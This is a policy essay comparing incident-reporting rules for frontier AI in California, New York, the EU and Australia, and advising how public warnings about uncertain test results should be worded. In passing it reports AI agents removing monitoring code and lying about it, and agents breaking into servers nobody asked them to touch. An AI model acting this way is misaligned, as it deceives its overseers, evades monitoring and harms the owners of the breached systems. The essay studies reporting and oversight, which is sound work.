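An incident report follows an event, such as a break-in or an injury, and is due within hours or days. Continuing information sharing happens at set intervals, such as every three months, or at stages of development, such as a model's release, whether or not there has been an incident.

A preliminary finding often can't be tied to a single event. A model does better than expected on one test, then on another, and nobody can say which day the company discovered a danger. Regular reports can include such evidence, but they are slow. If a company reports every three months, it will report a finding made at a random time about six weeks later on average, and one made the day after a report nearly three months later.

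Incident reports are faster but depend on someone deciding that an incident has occurred. A company can delay that decision by continuing to investigate, or decide that the event was a research finding, as OpenAI did with the wiki incident. A regulator that already receives regular reports can better question such decisions because it knows which models the company is running and has seen its test results.

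### What the three sets of rules require

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The EU Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Specific deadlines come from the general-purpose AI code of practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show how they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

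| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Death or injury from tampering with a model or losing control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to elicit this | Largely the same as California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
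| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Follow-up | Optional amended report | No fixed schedule | At least every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
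| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests, but officials may share reports within government | Confidential channel for summaries of internal-use risks | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
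| Does it reach a preliminary test result? | Only through periodic summaries and release reports | Only through periodic summaries and release reports | Only through the report due at release |

The starting point given for New York comes from Governor Kathy Hochul's office, which described the rule when it announced the agreement on the law in December 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the 72-hour limit as a marked departure from California's 15 days. Companies may eventually be able to use one report for several authorities, because the New York office can approve federal rules as an alternative standard, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

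The EU code's deadlines vary with the harm. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other serious harms. Reasonable suspicion that its model caused the harm is enough for a report. The code also requires follow-up reports, so a company can send a first report with few details and add more later. California allows amendments but doesn't require them, which gives a cautious lawyer some reason to wait until day 15 and file once.

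For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California, where the fine applies only to large developers. A company that size is unlikely to report anything embarrassing just to avoid a $1 million fine, though it might do so to avoid a public dispute with the state's attorney general.

### A trigger that needs no injury

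In both California and New York, a developer must report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. New York's version, which IRMI quotes, excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

The exception for tests is partly justified. Researchers deliberately tempt models to deceive them, sometimes thousands of times a day, and a state office couldn't read a report every time a model did. But a developer may first learn from such a test that a model will disable its monitoring. Under the exception, the company doesn't have to tell the state until the model does the same thing in real use.

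Two OpenAI coding agents that interfered with monitoring in October 2026 show how uncertain the boundary is. Neither was in a test designed to elicit this behaviour. The one that removed monitoring code later gave a false answer when asked about it. That might count as deception, but it isn't clear that the case materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. If it did, California's deadline was 21 October, 15 days after OpenAI detected the interference and one day after the company told the public. New York's deadline would have been 9 October if its law had been in force. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported the case to California, because such reports are confidential.

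More than one office may see a confidential report. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that California's attorney general or its Office of Emergency Services (OES), which receives the reports, may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, among others. Sharing helps if a federal agency is better able to respond, but it also gives a company a reason to leave the steps of an attack out of the report and offer them to named officials by phone.

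### Summaries of internal risks and the ban on misleading statements

SB 53 covers preliminary findings mainly through its rules on internal use. Large developers must send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes this as a duty to report every three months, though a developer may propose another reasonable schedule. According to the law firm Sidley, the state must provide a confidential way to submit the summaries.

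The duty is only to summarise assessments. If engineers have a worrying result and nobody has turned it into an assessment, the company could argue that it has nothing to summarise. A summary can also omit the raw results, so officials may learn that the company considers a risk "low" without being able to check that rating.

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban limits what a company can say once it has a preliminary finding, but doesn't require it to announce the finding. Suppose a company's testers think there is a 10% chance that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The ban would let the company say nothing, or say that tests are continuing, but the company would probably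 break the law if it said it had seen no sign of such a danger.

The ban on misleading claims may therefore encourage silence, since a company can comply by making no claims. The mandatory reports limit this, because a developer has to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model.

### One weak test result under all three laws

Suppose a large Californian developer finishes testing an unreleased model on Monday 11 January 2027. With a tester giving it directions, the model took over a simulated hospital network with no active defenders in 2 of 10 attempts. The company's experts estimate a 10% chance that the model could greatly help a real attacker. A few hundred engineers are using it for ordinary work, and the company may release it in the summer.

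California's 15-day reporting deadline doesn't apply, because nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't deceived anyone. The company may have to mention the risk in its next summary to OES. If it sent the last one on 31 December and reports every three months, the next is due on 31 March, 79 days after the test.

Even that duty is doubtful. The summaries cover risks from internal use, and the company could say that this test concerned what outsiders might do after a release. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk is also a problem, because it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A model that coaches a hacker through every step may fall outside the definition, however much damage the hacker could do. If the test had concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, giving a person expert-level help would have been enough, provided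 that the risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage was foreseeable and material.

New York uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Its 72-hour deadline also depends on an incident, so it doesn't cover a finding made before one occurs. New York has a separate channel for summaries of internal risks, but it has much the same gaps as California's.

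There has been no serious incident to report in Europe either. The company may already have had to tell the Commission about the model, because a developer must do so within two weeks of knowing that a general-purpose model will cross the Act's computing threshold. But that notice doesn't include the test result. Under the code, the company must give the EU's AI Office a full report on the model's risks by the time it releases the model there, with a short extension in some cases. If the release is on 1 July, officials could learn of the result 171 days after the test. If the company never sells the model in Europe and uses it only for internal work, it may not have to report the result at all.

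So on 12 January, none of the three laws clearly requires the company to tell any official what it has found. An employee might choose to tell the state's attorney general, but whether the law would protect them depends on their job and on how specific the danger is. The company's own estimate is 50 times the threshold of about 0.2% for a confidential notice, which the earlier calculation reached using illustrative costs.

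If the model escaped the simulation and a patient at a real hospital died as a result, the company would have to report it within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. In Europe it would have ten days to report the death, or two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital. If the patient was instead alive but in danger, California would require the company to contact an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These reports would help with the response, but they would come too late to warn the hospital before the attack.

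### What New York gave up

The legislature's first version of the RAISE Act came closer to covering early evidence. According to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, the bill covered both harm that had already happened and events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested. The 72-hour reporting period also began once the developer learned enough to form a "reasonable belief" that such an incident had occurred.

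The Medicare breach might well have qualified under that definition, since OpenAI's agent broke into a server that nobody had asked it to attack. It probably doesn't qualify under the final law, because it injured no one. New York kept the short deadline but narrowed the list of events to match California's. For a preliminary finding, the wider list would have been more useful than the shorter deadline, because the deadline applies only to events on the list.

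The narrower definition has some advantages. Companies can comply with two states' laws in much the same way, and "could cause" might have covered almost every strange thing an agent does. A middle course would be to require a confidential notice when evidence reasonably supports the conclusion that a model poses a substantial risk. American chemical companies have worked under a similar standard since the 1970s.

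California's suit against OpenAI also shows how much falls outside the new incident laws. The attorney general relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which are much older and more general. SB 53's incident rules would probably have been hard to use in a case about a break-in that hurt nobody. The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, though a court might count them differently. The state also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

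### Australia after the Medicare breach

OpenAI emailed Services Australia 83 days after its agent had broken into the Medicare portal. At the time, Australia did not specifically require AI developers to report such incidents. On 10 November 2026 the government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the case and accepted all of them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they include considering compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving AI agents.

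That would be broader than the American laws, because an agent can misbehave without hurting anyone. The review also recommended exploring protections for companies that report near misses and vulnerabilities. The government hasn't released the full review. Prime Minister Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

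On the same day, the government said it would create an AI safety regulator and require frontier developers to notify it of incidents "rapidly". Developers would also have to allow independent evaluations of their models and publish safety frameworks. The government didn't say how many hours developers would have to report an incident, what counts as one or which companies the rules will cover. It plans to introduce a bill in 2027, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24. ČT24 also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome compulsory reporting. Both companies acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary.

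A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the Medicare delay, because OpenAI took weeks to find the breach and no deadline applies to a breach the company hasn't noticed. Rules on monitoring would have to address the delay in detection.

Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence has since published its final report, with 46 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the report calls for clear deadlines for incident reports and for independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to developers' systems. Such evaluators could see a weak test result the day it came in, without waiting for the company to decide it was reportable. None of this was law as of early December.

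### Should a report be usable against the company that made it?

The committee also wants to extend what Australia calls limited-use protections. If a company had to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, regulators couldn't use that information as grounds for penalising it. They could still investigate independently and penalise the company based on what they found.

Suppose a company's agent has broken into a server, and the fine for the break-in is $50 million. If the company stays silent, there is a 10% chance that someone else will find out, so its expected fine is $5 million. If it reports the break-in and the regulator can use the report against it, it pays the full $50 million, so a company that cares only about money won't report.

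With limited-use protection, the regulator has to find its own evidence. It knows where to look, so let the chance of a fine be 20%. Reporting then has an expected cost of $10 million, which is much better than $50 million but still twice the cost of silence. The law therefore also needs a penalty for not reporting. Let F be the extra fine for a company that stayed silent and got caught. Reporting is cheaper when

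0.1 × (50 + F) > 10,

so F has to exceed $50 million. Without the protection, the right-hand side is 50 and F has to exceed $450 million. The inputs are invented, but protection makes honest reporting possible with much smaller fines, and legislators may be more willing to pass those.

A reckless company might report everything to protect itself. Letting regulators investigate independently would partly address this, although the company would probably argue in court that regulators would never have looked without its report. Lawmakers could also deny the protection to late or misleading reports.

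It isn't settled which disclosures would be protected. Piper Alderman described the committee's earlier letter, of 12 October, as covering information that companies disclose voluntarily, whereas the final report covers information they are required to give. Many preliminary findings would fall below any compulsory reporting threshold, so a company might report them only if voluntary disclosures were protected too. The government has agreed to explore similar protections but didn't include them in its announcement.

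It has also agreed to consider a proposal that could have the opposite effect. The rapid review suggested making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model it has developed. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, calls this a "failure to prevent" offence. The offence could make companies more careful, but a company that fears prosecution will have its lawyers read every notice before sending it. If Australia adopts both ideas, it will need to say clearly whether the protection applies to criminal cases.

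Britain is at an earlier stage. In November 2026, a House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which called for an AI safety and security bill. *Guardrails for growth* lists the lack of compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses among ten gaps in the country's safeguards, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can test models only when developers cooperate.

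### Proposals for reporting a capability before anyone uses it

Two groups of researchers proposed reporting systems in 2024 that would handle the hospital-network example better. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should report safety-critical information to government, other companies and experts outside government and industry. The information would help regulators design better rules and help other developers make better decisions about their own models. The proposal covers capabilities and risks as well as harm that has already occurred, and it allows for both voluntary and compulsory reporting.

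Sharing a finding with competitors is unusual, but if one company finds that its model can attack hospital networks, others with similar models probably have the same problem and may not have looked for it. A warning such as "Check whether your model can do this when someone directs it step by step" might be enough, without sharing the test itself. A company may still fear revealing how advanced its next model is, so the regulator could pass the warning on without naming its source.

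In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) propose a more specific process for the United States. A dual-use capability is one that people can use for good or harm, such as finding flaws in software. A finder, who may be a developer or an outside researcher, sends evidence of such a capability to a coordinator. The coordinator passes noteworthy reports to defenders, such as government agencies with the relevant expertise, for further analysis and a response. The goal is to give defenders as much time as possible.

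The developer in the example would send the coordinator its 2-in-10 result, the test conditions and its 10% estimate. The coordinator might ask a cybersecurity agency whether real hospitals have the weaknesses that the model used, and ask government testers to repeat the test with defenders present. Hospitals might be repairing the most exposed systems within a few weeks, without anyone having had to decide whether the result was an "incident".

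The process is adapted from software security, but it doesn't depend on anyone fixing the model, because defenders can protect the targets instead. The coordinator can give each defender only the evidence it needs.

Its weakness is that it depends entirely on the coordinator. A coordinator that can't tell noteworthy reports from routine ones will either send defenders too many notices or hold back an important one. It would also hold the most dangerous test results in the country, which would make it an obvious target for spies. A small, well-protected office could probably do the job, but only with staff skilled enough to judge the reports rather than just collect them.

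### Early notice or finished analysis?

Governments disagree about how much a company should know before it reports an incident to them. On 13 October 2026 Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said his country and others had asked the big AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company contacts an affected organisation immediately "when we're confident that we've identified something". The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that he didn't commit to a timeline.

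Lehane said some governments want "a really deep analysis" before they hear from the company, while others "just want to know as soon as we know". He thought governments should set their own deadlines within a common set of standards, and he supported legislation. He conceded that OpenAI should have been much faster in the Australian case.

There are good reasons to finish the analysis before reporting to regulators. Early reports are often wrong, and officials who pass them on to a minister may have to correct themselves days later. OpenAI was also searching 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging items for people to examine, and many of these were presumably harmless. If the company had passed on every one, the serious cases would have been harder to find.

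But Lehane's promise lets a company decide when it is confident, so "immediately" can mean a month after the first evidence. The volume of data explains why OpenAI was slow to find the Medicare breach, but not why the company then took at least 29 days to send an email.

How soon a developer reports should depend largely on who can check the evidence. When a model may have broken into someone else's system, the system's owner has logs that the developer lacks, as Services Australia did. The developer should therefore call the owner and the relevant agency as soon as it reasonably suspects a break-in.

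A suspected capability is different, because the developer has the model and nearly all the evidence. The British and American governments have arrangements to test some models before release and could check an early notice themselves. Singapore's October agreement with Anthropic covers testing standards and incident response but doesn't provide priority access to unreleased models. An early notice about an unreleased model would leave Singapore's officials worried and with little to examine. They might reasonably prefer to hear a few weeks later, when the notice could include another government's test results.

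The burden on regulators is probably smaller than it sounds. If developers sent 200 early notices a year and each took 16 hours to assess, the total would be 3,200 hours, which is the work of about two full-time officials. Ten times as many notices would need a staff of about 20. The assessors would have to be very good, and therefore expensive, but a government that wants to regulate frontier AI will need such people anyway.

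A duty to report on suspicion could also discourage companies from looking for dangers. If the reporting period starts when an engineer writes down a worry, managers may prefer that staff not record their worries. Limited-use protection would help, as would regular reports that list every dangerous-capability test a company has run. These reports would let a regulator notice if a developer stopped testing for cyberattack capabilities.

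A law can require both a fast notice and a careful one. It could give a company 72 hours from a reasonable suspicion to send a confidential notice marked "unconfirmed", then require updates every four weeks and a final report. In the hospital-network example, the company would have to send the first notice by 14 January. It would report the 2-in-10 result, the lack of defenders and the 10% estimate, give a phone number, and say that a better test was due the following week. If that test found nothing, the company would send a correction, and a few officials would have spent a day or two on a false alarm.

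## What should a public warning say?

A regulator with questions about a notice can phone the company. Most members of the public will see a headline and perhaps two paragraphs, and they have nobody to phone. A public warning therefore has to explain what the result means, in words that still make sense after a reporter has shortened them. Lay readers need to know:

- what the organisation found, described by what could happen to people;
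- how sure it is, and why;
- what it doesn't know yet;
- what it is doing about the danger;
- what they can do themselves, even if the answer is "nothing today";
- when they will hear more.

Much of the reasoning behind this list comes from the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who has studied risk since the 1970s. He starts from the decision that readers face. *Communicating scientific uncertainty* (Fischhoff and Davis, 2014) describes three kinds of decision. Some people are waiting for a signal to act, such as a warning to evacuate before a hurricane. Others are choosing among fixed options, such as medical treatments, or trying to create new ones, such as rules for a new technology. Somebody waiting for a signal mainly needs to know what to do and when, while a voter thinking about AI regulation needs to know how the danger arises and how good the evidence is.

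The writer then compares those decisions with what readers already believe, adds what is missing and corrects what is misunderstood. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) describes this method in *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*. If people wrongly think that a model attacked a real hospital, the warning should say that the hospital was simulated. Leaving out facts that readers want weakens the rest of the message, and so does including too many badly chosen facts, as the leaflets in medicine boxes do.

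"How sure, and why" is on the list because a finding can do harm without it. Fischhoff's essay *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that expert knowledge may have negative value if it creates unwarranted confidence, or if experts are so hesitant that someone else's exaggerated claim displaces theirs. A warning made up entirely of caveats risks being displaced in this way.

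The promise of an update draws on the World Health Organization's 2005 *Outbreak communication guidelines*, which say that the timing, candour and comprehensiveness of the first official announcement set the terms of public trust. An early announcement can't be comprehensive, but the organisation can still be candid by listing what it doesn't know and giving a date for the next report. WHO also observes that managers' willingness to share incomplete or alarming news depends on how well they think the public can tolerate it. A manager who expects panic will probably cut the list of unknowns first.

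### Nine ways to express doubt

In their 2019 review, van der Bles and colleagues sort expressions of direct uncertainty into nine kinds, from most to least precise. The table uses invented wording to apply them to Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts in AISI's test.

| Kind of expression | The finding in that form |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Full probability distribution | A graph of how probable each success rate is, from 0% to 100% |
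| 2. Summary of a distribution | "30%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 60%" |
| 3. Range, rounded figure or order of magnitude | "Between about one attempt in ten and six in ten" |
| 4. Category defined in advance | "Moderate", in a scheme that defines the word as 10% to 60% |
| 5. Qualifying words | "It will probably fail more often than it succeeds" |
| 6. List of possibilities | "The model may be skilled, or lucky, or the network may have been too easy" |
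| 7. Mention that uncertainty exists | "We can't be sure how often it would succeed" |
| 8. No mention of uncertainty | "It succeeds 30% of the time" |
| 9. Denial of uncertainty | "There is no doubt that it succeeds 30% of the time" |

The phrase "we cannot rule out" belongs on the seventh rung of the review's ladder. The bottom rung, denying that there is any uncertainty, is rarer in science than in politics. The review's examples include US vice-president Dick Cheney's statement in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction.

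A range is usually about as precise as a public warning should be. Few people can read a probability distribution, and ten attempts hardly provide enough data for one. But readers can misunderstand ranges too. In an early American study described in the review, people read that a chemical in drinking water would most likely cause cancer in 1 person in a million, and that the true risk could be anywhere from zero to 10 in a million. About half of them thought the highest number was correct. Other research found that adding a best estimate to a range led more people to see the middle as more likely than the ends. "Probably about 30%, but it could be anywhere from 11% to 60%" is therefore safer than the range alone.

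### What readers take "very unlikely" to mean

Organisations that report on risk often prefer to express probability in words with official definitions. *Verbal probabilities*, a 2019 study, notes that organisations from intelligence agencies to medical practices like words because numbers can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Words also help experts who disagree about the number endorse the same statement.

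The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, uses such a scheme. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand it. They gave 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers moved a slider to the probability they thought the panel had in mind. They also marked the lowest and highest values the panel could have meant.

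One group had no guidance, and a second could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third saw the official range printed beside each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range within the official one. The next table gives the median best estimates for the first two groups combined and the last two combined.

| Phrase | Official meaning | Median, word alone | Median, number beside word |
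| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Printing numbers in the sentence reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. That helped, but many readers were still wrong with the answer in front of them. The separate table of definitions helped less. With the table, only 13.5% of the ranges readers gave fell wholly inside the official ones, compared with 6.1% without it, excluding one phrase that the official table didn't list. A company that defines "very unlikely" in an appendix shouldn't expect many readers to interpret the phrase as defined.

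Readers misread probability words most badly at the low end of the scale, where most catastrophic risks are. A developer might write "very unlikely" to mean a 5% chance, and a typical reader who sees no number might take it to mean one in three. When Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its tests had missed severe misalignment, readers had no number to check their interpretation against.

Some of the error may come from the wording of the experiment's sentences. Budescu and colleagues rewrote four of them to get enough examples of the negative terms, which produced double negatives such as a statement that heat waves were "very unlikely" not to become more frequent. The volunteers also came from around one university. But Van der Bles and colleagues describe a later study by Budescu's team, covering 24 countries and 17 languages, in which readers again underestimated high probabilities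 and overestimated low ones. Putting numbers beside the words again brought their estimates closer to the official meanings.

"Unlikely" can also lead readers to think about why an event won't happen, even when they get the number right. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared it with positive phrases such as "there is a small possibility" in eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In the first experiment, participants put "unlikely" at about 19% on average and "a small possibility" at about 15%. Yet when they had to finish a sentence about a possible flood, 91% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why it wouldn't happen, compared with 21% of those who read "a small possibility".

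The wording also affected what readers thought of the science. In the second experiment, 48% believed that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22% when the scientist called it "a small possibility". Juanchich and colleagues also cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability".

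A range of 10–33% drew attention to the danger much as the positive phrase did. The wording didn't change how concerned people felt in that experiment, so a company can't assume that the positive phrase will alarm them more. For a warning, "there is a small chance, about 5%, that the model could do this" is better than "it is very unlikely that the model could do this".

A probability in a public warning will often be an expert judgement rather than a measured frequency. In 2019, EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* still called for research on how to explain subjective probabilities to laypeople. A warning should at least say when its probability is a judgement.

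### Probability and confidence are different things

Two companies could each announce a 10% chance that their model can attack a hospital network. The first company's model succeeded in about 100 of 1,000 realistic attempts. The second company asked five experts to guess after a single odd test. More testing will probably leave the first estimate near 10%, but it could move the second to 1% or 50%. Readers who see only "10%" can't tell which estimate is more likely to change.

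The IPCC uses separate scales for the probability of an outcome and for confidence in the finding, which is based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. In one report, the panel called 1983–2012 "very likely" the warmest 30-year period of the last 800 years in the northern hemisphere, with high confidence, and "likely" the warmest of the last 1,400 years, with only medium confidence. Readers can see that the claim about the longer period is less probable and that the older evidence is weaker.

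Readers can be misled when an organisation merges the scales. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of WHO, puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because the evidence that each can cause cancer is similarly convincing. Many people took this to mean that they were equally dangerous. An AI developer's "High" or "Critical" label can be misread in a similar way. It describes how dangerous the ability would be if the model had it, but readers can easily take it for the chance of a disaster or the strength of the evidence.

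A warning should also show how widely expert estimates vary, rather than give only an average. Van der Bles and colleagues quote Barack Obama's account of intelligence officers estimating the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a particular compound. Some said 30% or 40% and others 80% or 90%, and Obama told them that it was basically "50–50". That may have been a sensible summary for someone who had heard the whole argument, but the public, who hadn't, would learn more from "our experts' estimates run from 30% to 90%" than from "about even".

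The case for two scales rests more on logic than on experiment. According to the review, the IPCC's confidence scale had not been tested empirically, unlike its probability words. An ordinary sentence such as "This could easily change, because we have run only ten tests" may work better than a label.

### L'Aquila, 2009

In early 2009, small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a city of about 70,000 people in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was warning of a larger one based on radon gas measurements, a method seismologists considered unreliable. After a magnitude 4.1 shock on 30 March, Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, convened the national Major Risks Commission in the city. In a phone call tapped by investigators working on another case, he described the meeting as a media operation to calm people down.

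The experts met on 31 March for about an hour. According to the minutes, Enzo Boschi, head of the national geophysics institute, considered a repeat of the destructive 1703 earthquake unlikely in the short term, though he couldn't rule it out absolutely.

The public heard a much more comforting message from Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, who told a television reporter that the scientific community saw no danger, because the small shocks were releasing energy. He called the situation favourable and agreed that people could relax over a glass of wine. He had recorded the interview before the meeting, but it aired afterwards.

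The claim about energy was wrong. An earthquake one whole magnitude higher releases about 32 times as much energy, so a magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about 2,000 times as much as one of magnitude 4.1. A few months of small shocks can't use up the energy for a large one.

At 3.32am on 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck the city and killed 309 people. Many local families traditionally went outdoors after a tremor. Two shocks came in the hours before the earthquake, but relatives later testified that some of the dead had stayed inside because officials had reassured them.

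In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years. The judge, Marco Billi, faulted the seven for assessing the risk superficially and for giving reassurance that he linked to 29 of the deaths. He accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, though many reports said that Italy was jailing scientists for failing to predict it. None of the seven went to prison while they appealed. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both rulings a year later.

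The only conviction that survived was for telling people that they were safe. The courts punished no one for failing to predict the earthquake, and the appeal court overturned the six experts' convictions for what they had said in the meeting. The final outcome is a reason for anyone drafting a warning to avoid reassurance that the evidence doesn't support, but not a reason to say nothing. The first verdict may still have made some experts more reluctant to speak, since the six lived with their convictions for two years.

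Officials could have answered Giuliani truthfully by saying that nobody can predict earthquakes from radon. They went further and denied that there was a danger, which doesn't follow. A developer can make the same mistake when it rebuts an exaggerated rumour about its model and leaves the impression that the model is safe.

Officials could have warned residents honestly without evacuating the city. Suppose the small shocks had raised the chance of a destructive earthquake that week from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 (both figures are invented). Moving 70,000 people on a 1-in-1,000 chance would be hard to justify, but a family could reasonably choose an uncomfortable night in the car. Officials could have said: "There is a small chance of a destructive earthquake this week. Nobody can predict one, and these tremors don't make us safer. Many old buildings here could collapse. If you normally go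 outside after a shock, keep doing so."

### Rewriting "we cannot rule out"

Boschi's careful wording was close to what OpenAI said about Astra in August 2026. A stranger could read a bare version of it, "We cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold," in at least three ways.

- The model has crossed the threshold, and the company's lawyers have softened the admission.
- Nothing has happened. The sentence is a formality, like a label saying that a biscuit may contain traces of nuts.
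- The model has got past some kind of barrier and is now loose outside the company.

The first reader will expect attacks soon, the second will ignore the warning, and the third may start unplugging things. The company probably means that the model did well enough in early tests to need more testing, which none of the three has understood. Here is a version for an imaginary company, with every figure and date invented:

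> Our new model, which we have not released, broke into 4 of 10 practice computer networks last week. Our early guess is a 30% chance that it could break into well-protected real ones. That guess could easily change, because nobody was defending the practice networks and we don't yet know how the model would do against defenders. We have found no attacks on real networks. We have cut the model off from the internet, and government testers are checking our results. We won't release it before they finish. You don't need to do anything new today, but install security updates when they arrive. If you manage a network, test your backups this week. We will report again on Friday 14 August, even if we know nothing more.

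The warning drops the word "threshold" because it means nothing to someone who hasn't read the company's safety policy. The 30% figure addresses the first two misreadings, and the sentence about real networks addresses the third. The phrase "early guess" puts the low confidence right beside the number, so a reporter who quotes one will probably quote the other. The warning gives network managers a separate instruction because they can do more than most readers.

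A company's lawyers may object to publishing an estimate such as 30%, since a plaintiff could quote it later. Its engineers may object that the figure isn't solid enough. If the experts' guesses run from 5% to 80%, the engineers are right, and the company should publish that range instead. But if the company gives no numbers at all, readers will each make up their own.

The company should also test the text on people outside the field, because employees already know what "threshold" means. In the 2020 interview *Baruch Fischhoff: the importance of testing messages*, Fischhoff discusses why governments should test their messages before publishing them. In an afternoon, a company could ask 20 people to explain the warning in their own words. If 10% of the public would misread a sentence in a particular way, the chance that at least one of 20 randomly chosen readers would do so is 1 − 0.9²⁰,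 or about 88%.

### When readers can do almost nothing

The people of L'Aquila could have slept outdoors, but most people who read about a dangerous AI model have no comparable way to protect themselves. Installing updates helps against some cyberattacks, but household precautions do little against an engineered pandemic or a model that has escaped its developer's control.

Companies have often failed to tell users even about risks that users could do something about. In *How Should Companies Communicate the Risks of Large Language Models to Users?*, Cleaveland and Newman (2023) contrasted the 60-page system card for OpenAI's GPT-4 with ChatGPT's opening screen, which listed just three limitations. They called for warnings that users could act on. That is good advice for risks such as false answers or leaked passwords, but a company that applied it to catastrophic risk might be tempted to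 invent something for people to do. If a model might help someone build a biological weapon, telling users to change their passwords would waste their time and misrepresent the danger.

A warning is more honest if it says "there is nothing you need to do today" and then explains who can do something. It could state which agency is testing the model, what the company has promised to wait for, and what decision comes next. Readers are then in Fischhoff and Davis's third position, working out options that don't exist yet. They can ask a representative why no law requires the test, or whether the agency has enough staff. To do that, they need to know how strong the evidence is, just as much as someone deciding whether to evacuate does.

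A warning with no personal instruction may be easy to ignore. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparable, did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests several reasons, including that people avoid thinking about death and can't connect extinction to their own lives.

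Those results predate the Hugging Face break-in and the other incidents of 2026, which may have made the danger easier to imagine. They also measure what matters to a campaigner, who wants people to act, whereas a company with a preliminary finding owes people an accurate account of it. If the finding is about biological weapons, the company can't turn it into a story about jobs just because messages about jobs test better. It can, however, replace "existential risk" with a description of what the model did and whom that could hurt.

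### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

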